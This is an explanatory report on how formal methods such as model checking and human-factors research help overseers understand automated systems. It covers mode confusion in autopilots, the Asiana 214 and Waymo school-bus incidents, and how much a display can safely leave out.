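# Formal verification and human-factors methods for making complex systems understandable to overseers

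## What does an overseer need to know, and which two fields study it?

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor a system and intervene when its behaviour creates a risk. Pilots do this for autopilots, nurses for infusion pumps, and staff in remote centres for driverless cars. Few of them could follow the system's computations, even if they had time. Two research fields address this problem: formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what a system will do, and human-factors research, which studies what people can notice, understand and act on when they work with machines. Engineers who combine the two try to present what they can prove about a system in a form its overseer can use.

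An incident in Texas illustrates what an overseer has to know. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what followed. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, the agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash. The Austin school district had reported similar incidents, and in November the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles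 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

To answer correctly and in time, the agent had to know that the vehicle ahead was a school bus and that its signals were on at that moment. The agent also had to know that answering "No" would set the car moving, and that another driver passing the bus was not evidence that passing was legal. The agent did not need to know how the car's software recognises a bus. The useful knowledge is a small and fairly specific part of what one could know about the system.

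### When oversight is effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as supervision of a system by one or more people, who typically have the authority to influence its operation or effects. They hold that oversight's main purpose is to mitigate risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

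Causal power means that the person can change the system or its outcomes. A broken stop button doesn't provide this power and is only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation in which they must decide. Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can destroy it, as can a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides high rankings of applicants of colour lacks fitting intentions, but may meet the other three conditions.

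The first three conditions make up the paper's definition of moral responsibility. On this account, an overseer who never had the relevant knowledge is not responsible for the harm either, regardless of the job description. The definition is deliberately loose. What counts as "sufficient" or "fitting" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given case. Anyone applying Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, faces the same problem.

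The agent in Michigan, who moved the car with one word, had causal power. The false answer looks like a failure of epistemic access, but a lapse of attention would also have produced the "No", and that would be a failure of self-control.

This report is mainly concerned with epistemic access. According to Sterz and colleagues, this includes knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in, which risks are present, how one could intervene, what effect each intervention would have, and which effect is best. The knowledge can be incomplete, as long as the person knows enough to avert the risk. The paper lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from training to time pressure, and links fourteen of them to epistemic access but only five to causal power. These links are the team's judgement, not measurements, but they suggest that it is much easier to give someone a stop button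 than to give them epistemic access.

Some of what an overseer needs to know can be phrased as questions about the system. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a report from a seminar on software connected to sensors and machinery, gives examples. Can the system reach a certain state from its present one? What will it do under certain conditions, and which goal makes it do so? When is it having difficulty achieving a goal? At least the first question has an exact answer, given a model of the system.

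### What formal methods establish

Here is such a model, with four states, for an imaginary driverless car that meets a school bus. It does not describe Waymo's software.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (no signalling bus ahead) | a bus ahead starts signalling | Waiting |
| Waiting (stopped, signals on) | the agent answers "Yes" | Waiting |
| Waiting | the agent answers "No" | Passing |
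| Waiting | the signals go off | Clear |
| Clear (stopped, signals off) | the car moves off | Driving |
| Passing (moving past the bus, signals on) | the car leaves the bus behind | Driving |

A model of this kind, made of states and the events that lead from one to another, is a transition system. The next ingredient is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers often write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. In linear temporal logic (LTL) the rule for the school bus is

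$$\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{Passing}$$

The box stands for "always" and the hook for "not", so the formula means that the car is never in the state Passing in any run.

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state for a violation. The program starts in Driving and follows each possible event. From Driving it gets to Waiting, and from Waiting to Clear, to Passing or back to Waiting. Passing violates the specification, so the program stops and returns the path that led there, called a counterexample: a bus starts signalling, the agent answers "No", and the car passes. With four states, a person can find this path by eye, but real models can have millions of states.

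Suppose the designer changes the car so that after a "No" it keeps waiting while its own sensors detect the signals. The event "No" then leads from Waiting back to Waiting, the search finds only Driving, Waiting and Clear, and the specification holds. These three states also form a certificate, a justification that others can check without trusting the program. They only need to confirm that the set contains the starting state, that no event leads out of it, and that Passing is not in it. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, write that interest in certificates arose because model checkers had become so complex that people doubted their correctness.

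All of this is verification, which proves that the model has the stated property. Validation checks that the specification expresses what people want. A car that never moves again satisfies the rule above, and the rule forbids the car to pass even when a police officer waves it on. Searching the model's states won't reveal either defect, because neither violates the rule. Someone who knows about school buses and police officers has to read the specification and object. The model needs the same scrutiny, because the repaired version assumes that the sensors never err, and a car with sensors that good probably wouldn't have needed to ask.

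An English translation of a formula can seem faithful and still leave out part of its meaning. Baier and colleagues translate $\neg E\ U\ C$ as an effect E not occurring before a cause C. If E is "the car is passing" and C is "the signals are off", this sounds like the old rule, applied from the moment the car starts to wait. But under the usual definition of U ("until"), the formula also requires that the signals eventually go off. A bus with its lights stuck on therefore violates the formula, even though the car correctly keeps waiting. The repaired model satisfies the old rule's formula but not this one.

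### What human-factors research contributes

An overseer acts on a mental model, which is a set of beliefs about how the system works and what it will do next. When an overseer is wrong about which mode the machine is in, researchers call the error mode confusion. Overseers also need situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and foreseeing what follows from them. It goes out of date faster than a mental model. An engineer who has just walked into a control room may have an excellent mental model of the plant but no situation awareness.

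*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London, explains why automation tends to damage both. The argument mostly concerns chemical plants and similar industries, with examples from the flight deck. In Bainbridge's account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. Few designers give much thought to supporting these tasks. Usually the operator must check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

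Taking over from automation requires skills that decay without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. After years of only watching, a once-experienced operator can make it oscillate too. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people retrieve best what they use often. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have.

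Situation awareness suffers in a similar way, though Bainbridge's term was "working storage". Operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Operators on manual control might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who must act immediately has minimal information. A remote agent called to help a stopped car is in much the same position.

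Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most serious difficulty is that the computer decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since it is unclear on what grounds an operator should overrule a computer that is used because human judgement was not good enough.

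The paper argues from other researchers' data, and some of its remedies are modest, such as a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, and displays that show target values. Others are more demanding. If people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge did not expect human operators to handle failures that unfold within seconds. The paper says a plant where these can happen needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if no such response is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

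Later research named another part of the problem automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when the system works well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, the result may be what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". But people sometimes catch a machine's errors, and Sterz and colleagues call the research on human oversight mixed.

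### Why neither field is enough

Formal methods can relieve the overseer of one half of Bainbridge's impossible task, which is checking that the computer is following its rules. Nobody can do this in real time, but a proof can settle much of it before the system runs. The overseer is then free to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. This division of labour is probably the best reason to bring the two fields together, but it depends on the overseer understanding what the proof does and doesn't cover.

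Proofs do not provide that understanding by themselves. *A Classification of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Mathematics Education* (2021) observes that automatic provers can generate correct proofs that people cannot necessarily read. The leading geometry provers of the time used algebraic methods, and nobody could translate their results into human-readable proofs. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know whether a theorem holds, but a student learns little from such a proof, and an overseer's needs are closer to the student's. Baier and colleagues similarly point out that model checking shows whether a system meets its specification, with a justification, but usually gives no understanding of why the system behaves as it does. A school-bus counterexample with three steps is easy to follow, but one with several thousand is not.

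A clear display has the opposite weakness, because people can grasp it at a glance and still come away with a false belief. Bainbridge described how this happens in a process plant, where the automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control. Better graphics would only make the normal readings easier to see. *The dynamics of belief* (2022), on the visualisation of complex systems, therefore includes faithfulness among its principles, meaning that a visualisation must give access to how the system actually functions and must not conceal important properties. Checking this requires an exact account of the system to compare the visualisation with, which formal methods can supply. Human-factors research studies whether the visualisation helps people. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts the description of an explanation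 as a "contribution to understanding", and explaining is a social process in which information goes back and forth until the person's need is met.

### Perspicuous computing

The most explicit attempt to join the two fields is the Center for Perspicuous Computing in Germany, also known as Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248 (TRR 248), "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems". Saarland University and TU Dresden have run it with several partner institutes since January 2019. Its website gives the dictionary definition of "perspicuous" as clearly expressed and easily understood. *Towards Perspicuity Requirements*, a paper from the centre, uses "perspicuity" as an umbrella term for explainability, transparency, traceability and similar qualities.

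According to the centre, present-day systems compute results and pass them on but have no built-in concepts for accounting for them. *TRR 248*, the project page of the German Research Foundation (DFG), describes the centre's two-stage remedy. Formal methods first produce an explication, a mathematical structure that accounts for the system's behaviour. Visualisation, language processing and the study of human-computer interaction then turn it into an explanation that a person can understand. In the school-bus example, the path through Driving, Waiting and Passing is an explication. A message on the agent's screen that "No" will send the car past the bus could be an explanation, provided that the agent reads and understands it.

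The centre also divides its work by when someone needs to understand the system. At design time, engineers can still change the system, and a model checker could show them the dangerous "No" before any car is on the road. At run time, the overseer needs help within seconds, perhaps from a runtime monitor, a program that checks the running system against its specification. At inspection time, after a malfunction or when engineers want to improve the system, people ask what happened and why. Baier and colleagues, whose survey the centre helped to fund, loosely connect these times with two ways of reasoning about causes. Forward-looking analysis identifies which events and components can bring about an effect, and suits design time. Backward-looking analysis starts from an effect that has already happened, and suits inspection. Investigators in Austin would be reasoning backward if they asked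 whether the car would have stayed put had the agent answered "Yes".

A single project can span several of these stages. According to Center for Perspicuous Computing's *C1*, one group is developing a verifying compiler for monitoring programs, so that inspectors can have high confidence in the behaviour those programs record. It is also building immersive interfaces where inspectors and overseers can explore what would have happened under other conditions. Other projects on DFG's list deal with the safe handover of control between people and machines, and with societal risk.

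In November 2026 the centre won its third and last period of funding, about 13 million euros for 2027 to 2030, as TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) announced. Its roughly one hundred researchers come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. The official descriptions set out the centre's aims, with more detail on how to produce explications than on whether overseers understand them. DFG does report a growing emphasis on psychological research with the people who use such systems. The centre needs this research because no theorem can establish that an explication has become an explanation for the overseer.

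## How can model checking find behaviour that will surprise an operator?

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. A frequent cause is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about the system's mode and so predicts its behaviour from the wrong set of rules. Mode confusion is better suited to mathematical analysis than most misunderstandings, because a system has a limited number of modes and its designers have to write down what moves it from one to another. They can therefore search the design for situations that could confuse an operator before anyone uses the system.

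### What the crew of Asiana flight 214 believed

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. According to NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft towards the target altitude set on the control panel, which was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. An investigator quoted by Flight Safety Foundation explained that the pilot had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case of an aborted landing, and had apparently forgotten.

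The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, but these actions put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Cox, who investigated the operational side of the accident for the NTSB, reports that all three expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and keep the selected 137 knots. They had some reason to expect this, because the 777 has a "wakeup" feature that engages the autothrottle once the speed has been too low for one second, but wakeup does not work in HOLD. The throttles stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109. No one pushed them forward until 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137.

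The autothrottle on Asiana Airlines Flight 214 worked as designed, so checking it against its specification would presumably have found no fault. But the design did not match what pilots believed about it. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation. This was only part of the cause, since the crew also managed the descent badly, watched the speed too little and were slow to abandon the landing. The NTSB listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, as contributing factors.

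According to Cox, many of the other 777 pilots investigators spoke to did not know about the exception either. The training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise on wakeup did not show it. One instructor who had run into it on several approaches did teach it to students, including the pilot flying. During the approach, HOLD also appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot.

### Comparing a machine with a belief about it

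Test pilots in a simulator can find some of these mismatches, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposed trying every sequence on a much simplified model of a pilot.

The analyst first models the automation as a transition system that includes little beyond its modes and the events that change them. A second, simpler transition system represents what the operator believes about the automation. Both receive the same events, such as a button press or the aircraft's arrival at an altitude. The analyst also specifies which beliefs match which states of the automation. A model checker then searches every reachable combination of belief and state for a mismatch. Any counterexample is a scenario that would surprise an operator with those beliefs.

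Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a set rate, in IAS it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed, and in ALT HLD it stays level. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at a selected altitude. Without capture it keeps climbing. Near the selected altitude, the autopilot enters a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, by itself to level off smoothly, and it disarms capture when it does so.

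One crew was cleared to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, and chose VERT SPD. After passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to IAS. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to VERT SPD with capture no longer armed. The captain said "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm" as the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, and it levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Capture had armed, and the only sign of danger was that the word ALT had vanished from one window of a display. Rushby calls this the "kill-the-capture" surprise.

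Rushby modelled the pilot as holding two plausible beliefs. The first is that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The second is that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. Neither belief includes ALT CAP. This omission is not in itself a defect, because a good mental model leaves out whatever the pilot can safely ignore, and a pilot may well regard ALT CAP as just the way the autopilot carries out a capture.

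The model of the autopilot has two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The model of the pilot has one, whether capture is on. Six rules change these variables. Four stand for the pilot's actions (selecting VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD, and pressing the capture button), and two for the aircraft getting near the altitude and arriving at it. In the notation of temporal logic, the property to check is

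$$\Box\,\bigl(\mathit{believed}\leftrightarrow(\mathit{armed}\ \lor\ \mathit{pitch}=\text{ALT CAP})\bigr)$$

In words, the pilot always believes that capture is on exactly when it is armed or the autopilot is in ALT CAP. Those are the two conditions in which the autopilot is set to level off. Rushby used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a tool from Stanford that applies the rules in every possible order. On a 400 MHz Pentium II it took 0.24 seconds to find this run:

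| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot believes capture is on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | no | no |
| The pilot presses the capture button | VERT SPD | yes | yes |
| The aircraft gets near the altitude | ALT CAP | no | yes |
| The pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | no | yes |

The two sides disagree after the third event in the table, and the aircraft will climb through its altitude. The property still held one step earlier because the autopilot was in ALT CAP. The run is the same as the captain's sequence, except that it skips IAS mode.

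The model contains no altitudes or climb rates, and it allows impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. For a property of this kind, this looseness can cause false alarms but not missed violations, because if no run of the loose model breaks the property, no run of a stricter one does. A wrong rule is more serious, and Rushby did not know whether these rules matched the real autopilot, since the example was only meant to explain the method.

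### Three attempts at a repair

The simulator study had already exposed this surprise, so finding it again mainly showed that the method works. The attempts to fix the autopilot are more informative. In *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, Leveson and Palmer (1997) had looked for software features that contribute to operators' mistakes. They analysed the MD-88 case by hand and proposed that the autopilot keep capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude, disarming it on entering ALT HLD instead of ALT CAP.

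Rushby put these changes into the model, and Murφ found a new surprise. If the pilot arms capture and then selects ALT HLD, the autopilot disarms capture while the pilot believes it is still armed. Leveson and Palmer's specification contained the same problem. They had not reported it, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with the autopilot's other goals.

Rushby next let ALT HLD suspend capture without disarming it. Murφ found another surprise. The pilot arms capture, the autopilot enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. Capture is now off, as the pilot believes, but the autopilot is still in ALT CAP and levels off anyway. Rushby's last change made the autopilot ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. Murφ searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

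This final result is weaker than it looks. In Rushby's code, a single condition blocks both the autopilot's response to the button and the change in the pilot's belief. The modelled pilot's beliefs were supposed to leave out ALT CAP, but this condition builds in the knowledge that pressing the button during ALT CAP does nothing. A real pilot who pressed it expecting it to work would still be surprised. Rushby chose this fix for simplicity and wrote that the best solution was not obvious.

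Pilots also forget things, so Rushby added a rule called "whoops", which can flip the pilot's belief at any moment. Murφ then found many errors. The remedy was a light that is on exactly when capture is armed. The imaginary pilot reads it before every action, and Murφ compares belief with reality only after the pilot's actions, when the pilot needs to predict what those actions will do. With the light, Murφ found no errors. The light therefore carries enough information, but the analysis assumes that the pilot looks at it, and at San Francisco nobody took in the HOLD shown on the display.

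### Searching a design for known traps

Nancy Leveson's group started from the design, with a list of features that had led to mode confusion in the past. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, give the original six:

- ambiguous interfaces, for example an input that the system interprets differently in different modes
- inconsistent system behaviour
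- indirect mode changes, which happen without an explicit command from the operator
- limits on the operator's authority
- unintended side effects
- lack of appropriate feedback

By the time Rushby wrote, the list had grown to about 15 entries. An analyst can check a specification against it by hand, which is how Leveson and Palmer noticed that the MD-88 autopilot enters ALT CAP on its own. But the same case persuaded the group that they needed a simple model of how the user sees the software as well as the specification.

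Rodriguez and colleagues compared the automation's specification with a model of what a pilot's guide leads users to expect, and with a model of the pilot's tasks. They based their example on the MD-11's flight management system but made up much of the detail, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. In their version, an aircraft that is descending too fast for an approaching speed limit will level off by itself. The pilot sees the message "SPD limit exceed", but the mode display stays the same, so the pilot cannot tell that the mode has changed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found two similar messages that need different responses. "ADD DRAG" means the pilot must use the speed brakes, while "REDUCE DRAG" requires nothing, because the automation will add thrust if the speed keeps falling. Finally, the guide and the specification differed on what triggers the change from cruise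 to early descent. They could not tell from the analysis how much these features would matter in a cockpit, and left that to human-factors experts.

In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins tried to turn some of Leveson's categories into formulas. They studied a flight guidance system for a business jet, which compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and computes steering commands. Their specification was a simplified composite of several real systems.

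They wrote a statement they expected to be false, such as "no mode ever changes without input from the crew", and had the theorem prover PVS attempt a brute-force proof. The cases left over when the proof failed were the indirect mode changes. In one of them, the aircraft exceeds its speed limit while the flight director, the display that shows guidance to the crew, is off. This turns the flight director on and puts the system into its basic roll and pitch modes, although nobody has touched a control.

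Applying the same method to the claim that every crew input changes a mode produced a list of "ignored" inputs, including a turn of the wheel that adjusts vertical speed and pitch. That wheel is presumably meant to change a target value, so there is no reason for the mode to change too. The definition therefore includes harmless behaviour as well as behaviour that could surprise the crew, and Butler and colleagues offered it only as a simple illustration of inconsistency. They also proved properties the system should have, for instance that its lateral guidance is in go-around mode exactly when its vertical guidance is. They had identified more than 50 key properties by then.

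The team wanted pilots to inspect the logic as well, so they connected an executable version of the model to a mock-up of the flight deck and added a screen that showed the modes changing as someone pressed the buttons. Miller and Potts describe using this setup in reviews with designers, pilots and human-factors experts, alongside the mathematical analysis. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl returned to the problem a few years later in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (2003).

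Formulas of this kind need no model of the pilot, which makes them easier to apply than Rushby's method but limits what they can find. By Butler and colleagues' definition, the change to HOLD on the Asiana flight was not indirect, because the pilot had just moved the levers. It looks more like an unintended side effect, which can't be defined without knowing what the pilot intended. Rushby's method would easily detect the problem if the model of the pilot included the belief that wakeup always works. The autothrottle's rules exclude wakeup in HOLD, so the two models would diverge within a few events. But someone first has to think of including that belief, which is much easier after an accident.

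Rushby also considered stating the pilot's expectations as formulas and found them a poor substitute for a second transition system. Even a simple-sounding expectation, such as "If the pilot arms capture, the aircraft eventually reaches the altitude and holds it", needs an exception for a pilot who cancels the capture, and the model would have to include some physics of climbing.

### Which disagreements matter?

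A checker that reports every disagreement may report too many. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, analysed the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. They found 23 transitions where the standard allowed systems built to the same specification to behave differently, and 52 that violated at least one property meant to catch poor communication of the system's state to the driver. They did not want to remove every ambiguity, because a car that reported everything would give the driver too much information.

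Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, had already offered a definition that counts only disagreements relevant to safety. Their example was Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user. They compare the machine as the user perceives it, P, with the user's mental model, S, after stripping both of details that do not affect safety. Speeds of 81.5 and 82 centimetres per second, for instance, both become "fast". There is no mode confusion if

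$$\mathrm{traces}(P)\subseteq\mathrm{traces}(S)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{failures}(P)\subseteq\mathrm{failures}(S)$$

A trace is a sequence of events that can happen, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. If every trace of the machine is also a trace of the user's mental model, the machine never does anything the user has ruled out. If every failure of the machine is also a failure of that model, the machine never refuses to do something the user is counting on. Computer scientists call this relation between machine and model failure refinement, and existing tools can check it automatically.

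Under this definition, users who know they can't predict what the machine will do next are not confused, because their mental model allows for either outcome. An MD-88 pilot who thought "capture may or may not still be on" would not be surprised in this sense. But the pilot would have to keep both possibilities in mind until something showed which was true, and Bredereke and Lankenau note that the possibilities can soon become too many to handle.

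Bredereke and Lankenau's definition also lets them sort mode confusions by cause. The user may have failed to observe an event, may have false beliefs about the machine, or may have wrongly dismissed something as irrelevant to safety. Hourizi and Johnson had argued that the underlying problem in automation-related crashes is a "knowledge gap": operators do not perceive enough to keep track of the mode. Bredereke and Lankenau use their classification to reply that this gap is mode confusion caused by failed observation.

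They are right by definition, but the reply does not help the model checker address the problem. In practice, they first make sure that the user's senses pass on every relevant event, and only then run the tool. They write that it is a question for psychologists whether the user mentally registers an event that reaches the eyes. The Asiana pilot missed the word HOLD and also did not know what it implied. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, similarly separates inadequate mental models from inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that they need different remedies.

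### Where the operator's beliefs come from

The hardest objection to Rushby's method is that nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, and real beliefs may be vaguer and less consistent than any transition system. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) note that psychologists can elicit an individual's model through observation and questionnaires, but they prefer a generic model because comparing a design with one person's beliefs reveals little about the design. An analyst can extract a generic model from training material, or start from a simple requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle". They also cite cognitive studies suggesting that mental models tend to be fairly simple and can be represented as state machines.

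A model built from training material captures what operators were taught, which may differ from what they remember. Asiana's slides left out the exception to wakeup, so a model based on them would have contained the pilots' false belief, and a checker could have exposed it. If the slides had mentioned the exception, the model would have matched the aircraft's behaviour and the checker would have reported nothing, even if many pilots had forgotten the exception. The pilot flying had heard about it from an instructor.

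Rushby replies that the method looks for error-prone designs, not psychological insight. If the autopilot violates a natural expectation, the designer should know, whoever holds that expectation. This is a good defence of the surprises that the method finds, but it gives much less support to a clean result, which covers only the beliefs that somebody thought to model. Rushby accepts that the method cannot detect trouble caused by overloaded attention or by difficulty in recalling the right mental model. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out more generally, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, that an invalid model can produce problems that the real system does not have and miss ones that it does.

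Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe later asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which an aircraft's automation did something unexpected, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. These figures do not show how often pilots would be surprised in flight, because explaining an event on request is different from predicting it. But they are evidence against relying on one generic mental model, at least for the hardest event, which four in five pilots could not fully explain. The large differences between events also suggest that some automation behaviour is much harder to understand than the rest, which supports Rushby's focus on the design. The wrong explanations may be the most useful to an analyst, because each is a belief that some pilot holds and therefore a candidate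 for the second transition system.

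## How much can a display leave out and still be correct?

No display shows everything a machine does. The omitted details often don't matter, but one that is usually safe to ignore, like ALT CAP on the MD-88, can occasionally surprise the operator. Designers have mostly used intuition to decide what to hide, and relied on simulation and testing to catch mistakes. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani show how to calculate what to hide instead. They consider only what information the operator needs and when, not icons, colours or layout.

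### A transmission with eight states

Their main example is a semi-automatic vehicle transmission with three speeds, Low, Medium and High. The driver changes speed by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. Within each speed, the transmission also shifts by itself between "torque modes", which makes eight states in all.

| State | Lever up leads to | Lever down leads to | Automatic shifts lead to |
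|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (start) | Medium | – | L2 |
| L2 | Medium | – | L1 or L3 |
| L3 | High | – | L2 |
| M1 | High | Low | M2 |
| M2 | High | Low | M1 |
| H1 | – | Medium | H2 |
| H2 | – | Medium | H1 or H3 |
| H3 | – | Medium | H2 |

The driver needs to know which speed the transmission is in and which one it will enter next. The obvious display, with three labels for Low, Medium and High, fails because of L3. A driver who sees "Low" and pushes the lever up will usually get Medium but sometimes High, and can't tell from the display which it will be.

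To check a proposed display, Heymann and Degani write down a user model, which is the transition system that the display and the manual together give the user. As in Rushby's method, they run it in parallel with the machine and look at every pair of states the two can reach. The display and user model are correct for the task if none of these pairs has one of the following defects:

- In an error state, the user model indicates the wrong speed. For example, it indicates High while the transmission is in Medium.
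- In a blocking state, the machine can produce an event that the user model has no place for. For example, the transmission shifts from L1 to L2, but the manual says that there are no automatic shifts in Low.
- In an augmenting state, the user model allows an event that the machine cannot perform. For example, the manual says that the driver can push the lever up in High.

Heymann and Degani check for error states and blocking states in their report. A third criterion rules out augmenting states. All three criteria apply to the display and the user model together, so training can sometimes make up for what the display omits. A driver who can hear the engine shift and has learned to count the shifts may not need an indicator for the torque modes.

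### From eight states to five

A display of all eight states would be correct, because the user model would be a copy of the machine. Heymann and Degani shrink the user model by looking for states that the driver never needs to tell apart. They call two states compatible if both have the same speed and any sequence of events possible from both leads to the same speed whichever state it starts from.

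The procedure finds the compatible pairs of states by elimination. It lists every pair and crosses out those whose two states belong to different speeds. It then crosses out any pair from which a single event leads to a pair already crossed out, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

In the transmission, L2 and L3 are incompatible because the lever leads to Medium from L2 and to High from L3. L1 and L3 are incompatible for the same reason. The lever leads to Medium from both L1 and L2, but an automatic up-shift takes them to L2 and L3, which are incompatible, so L1 and L2 are incompatible too. M1 and M2 remain compatible. Pushing the lever up takes them to different high states, but all the high states are compatible with each other.

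The smallest correct display therefore has five states. It has one label each for Medium and High, but keeps L1, L2 and L3 separate. This is slightly odd, because the driver's task is defined without reference to torque modes, and L1 and L2 respond to the lever in the same way. The driver has to distinguish them only because one is a single shift away from L3 and the other is two.

Removing one more distinction makes the display incorrect. Heymann and Degani tried a version with two low states, in which the first automatic up-shift moves the user model from Low-1 to Low-2, and pushing the lever up then moves it to High. They found an error state in their check: if the transmission shifts from L1 to L2 and the driver then pushes the lever up, the user model indicates High while the transmission is in M1. Grouping L1 with L2 also fails, because after an up-shift the driver would not know whether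 the transmission had moved within the group or left it for L3.

A display can also show fewer events. It can omit an event that never changes its state, and events that always have the same effect can share one signal. Neither rule applies to the transmission, but both apply to Heymann and Degani's second example, an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions. They reduce it to five states and 16 transitions, dropping one event and giving two others a common signal.

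### Full control

Their merging rule compares two states only on events that both allow, so it can merge a state that accepts a command with one that doesn't. The reduced model may then include a command that does nothing when the user tries it. *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) closes this gap by treating three kinds of event differently. The user triggers commands, such as moving the lever. The machine triggers observations, such as an audible gear shift, which the user perceives. Internal events happen without the user perceiving anything.

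A user model allows full control of a machine if the following holds after every sequence of commands and observations that both can go through:

$$A^c(s_M)=A^c(s_U)\quad\text{and}\quad A^o(s_M)\subseteq A^o(s_U)$$

Here $s_M$ is the state the machine has reached and $s_U$ is the state of the user model. $A^c$ stands for the commands available in a state and $A^o$ for the observations possible there. The condition requires that the commands the user expects are exactly those available, and that the user model allows every observation the machine can produce. A model checker can test this automatically.

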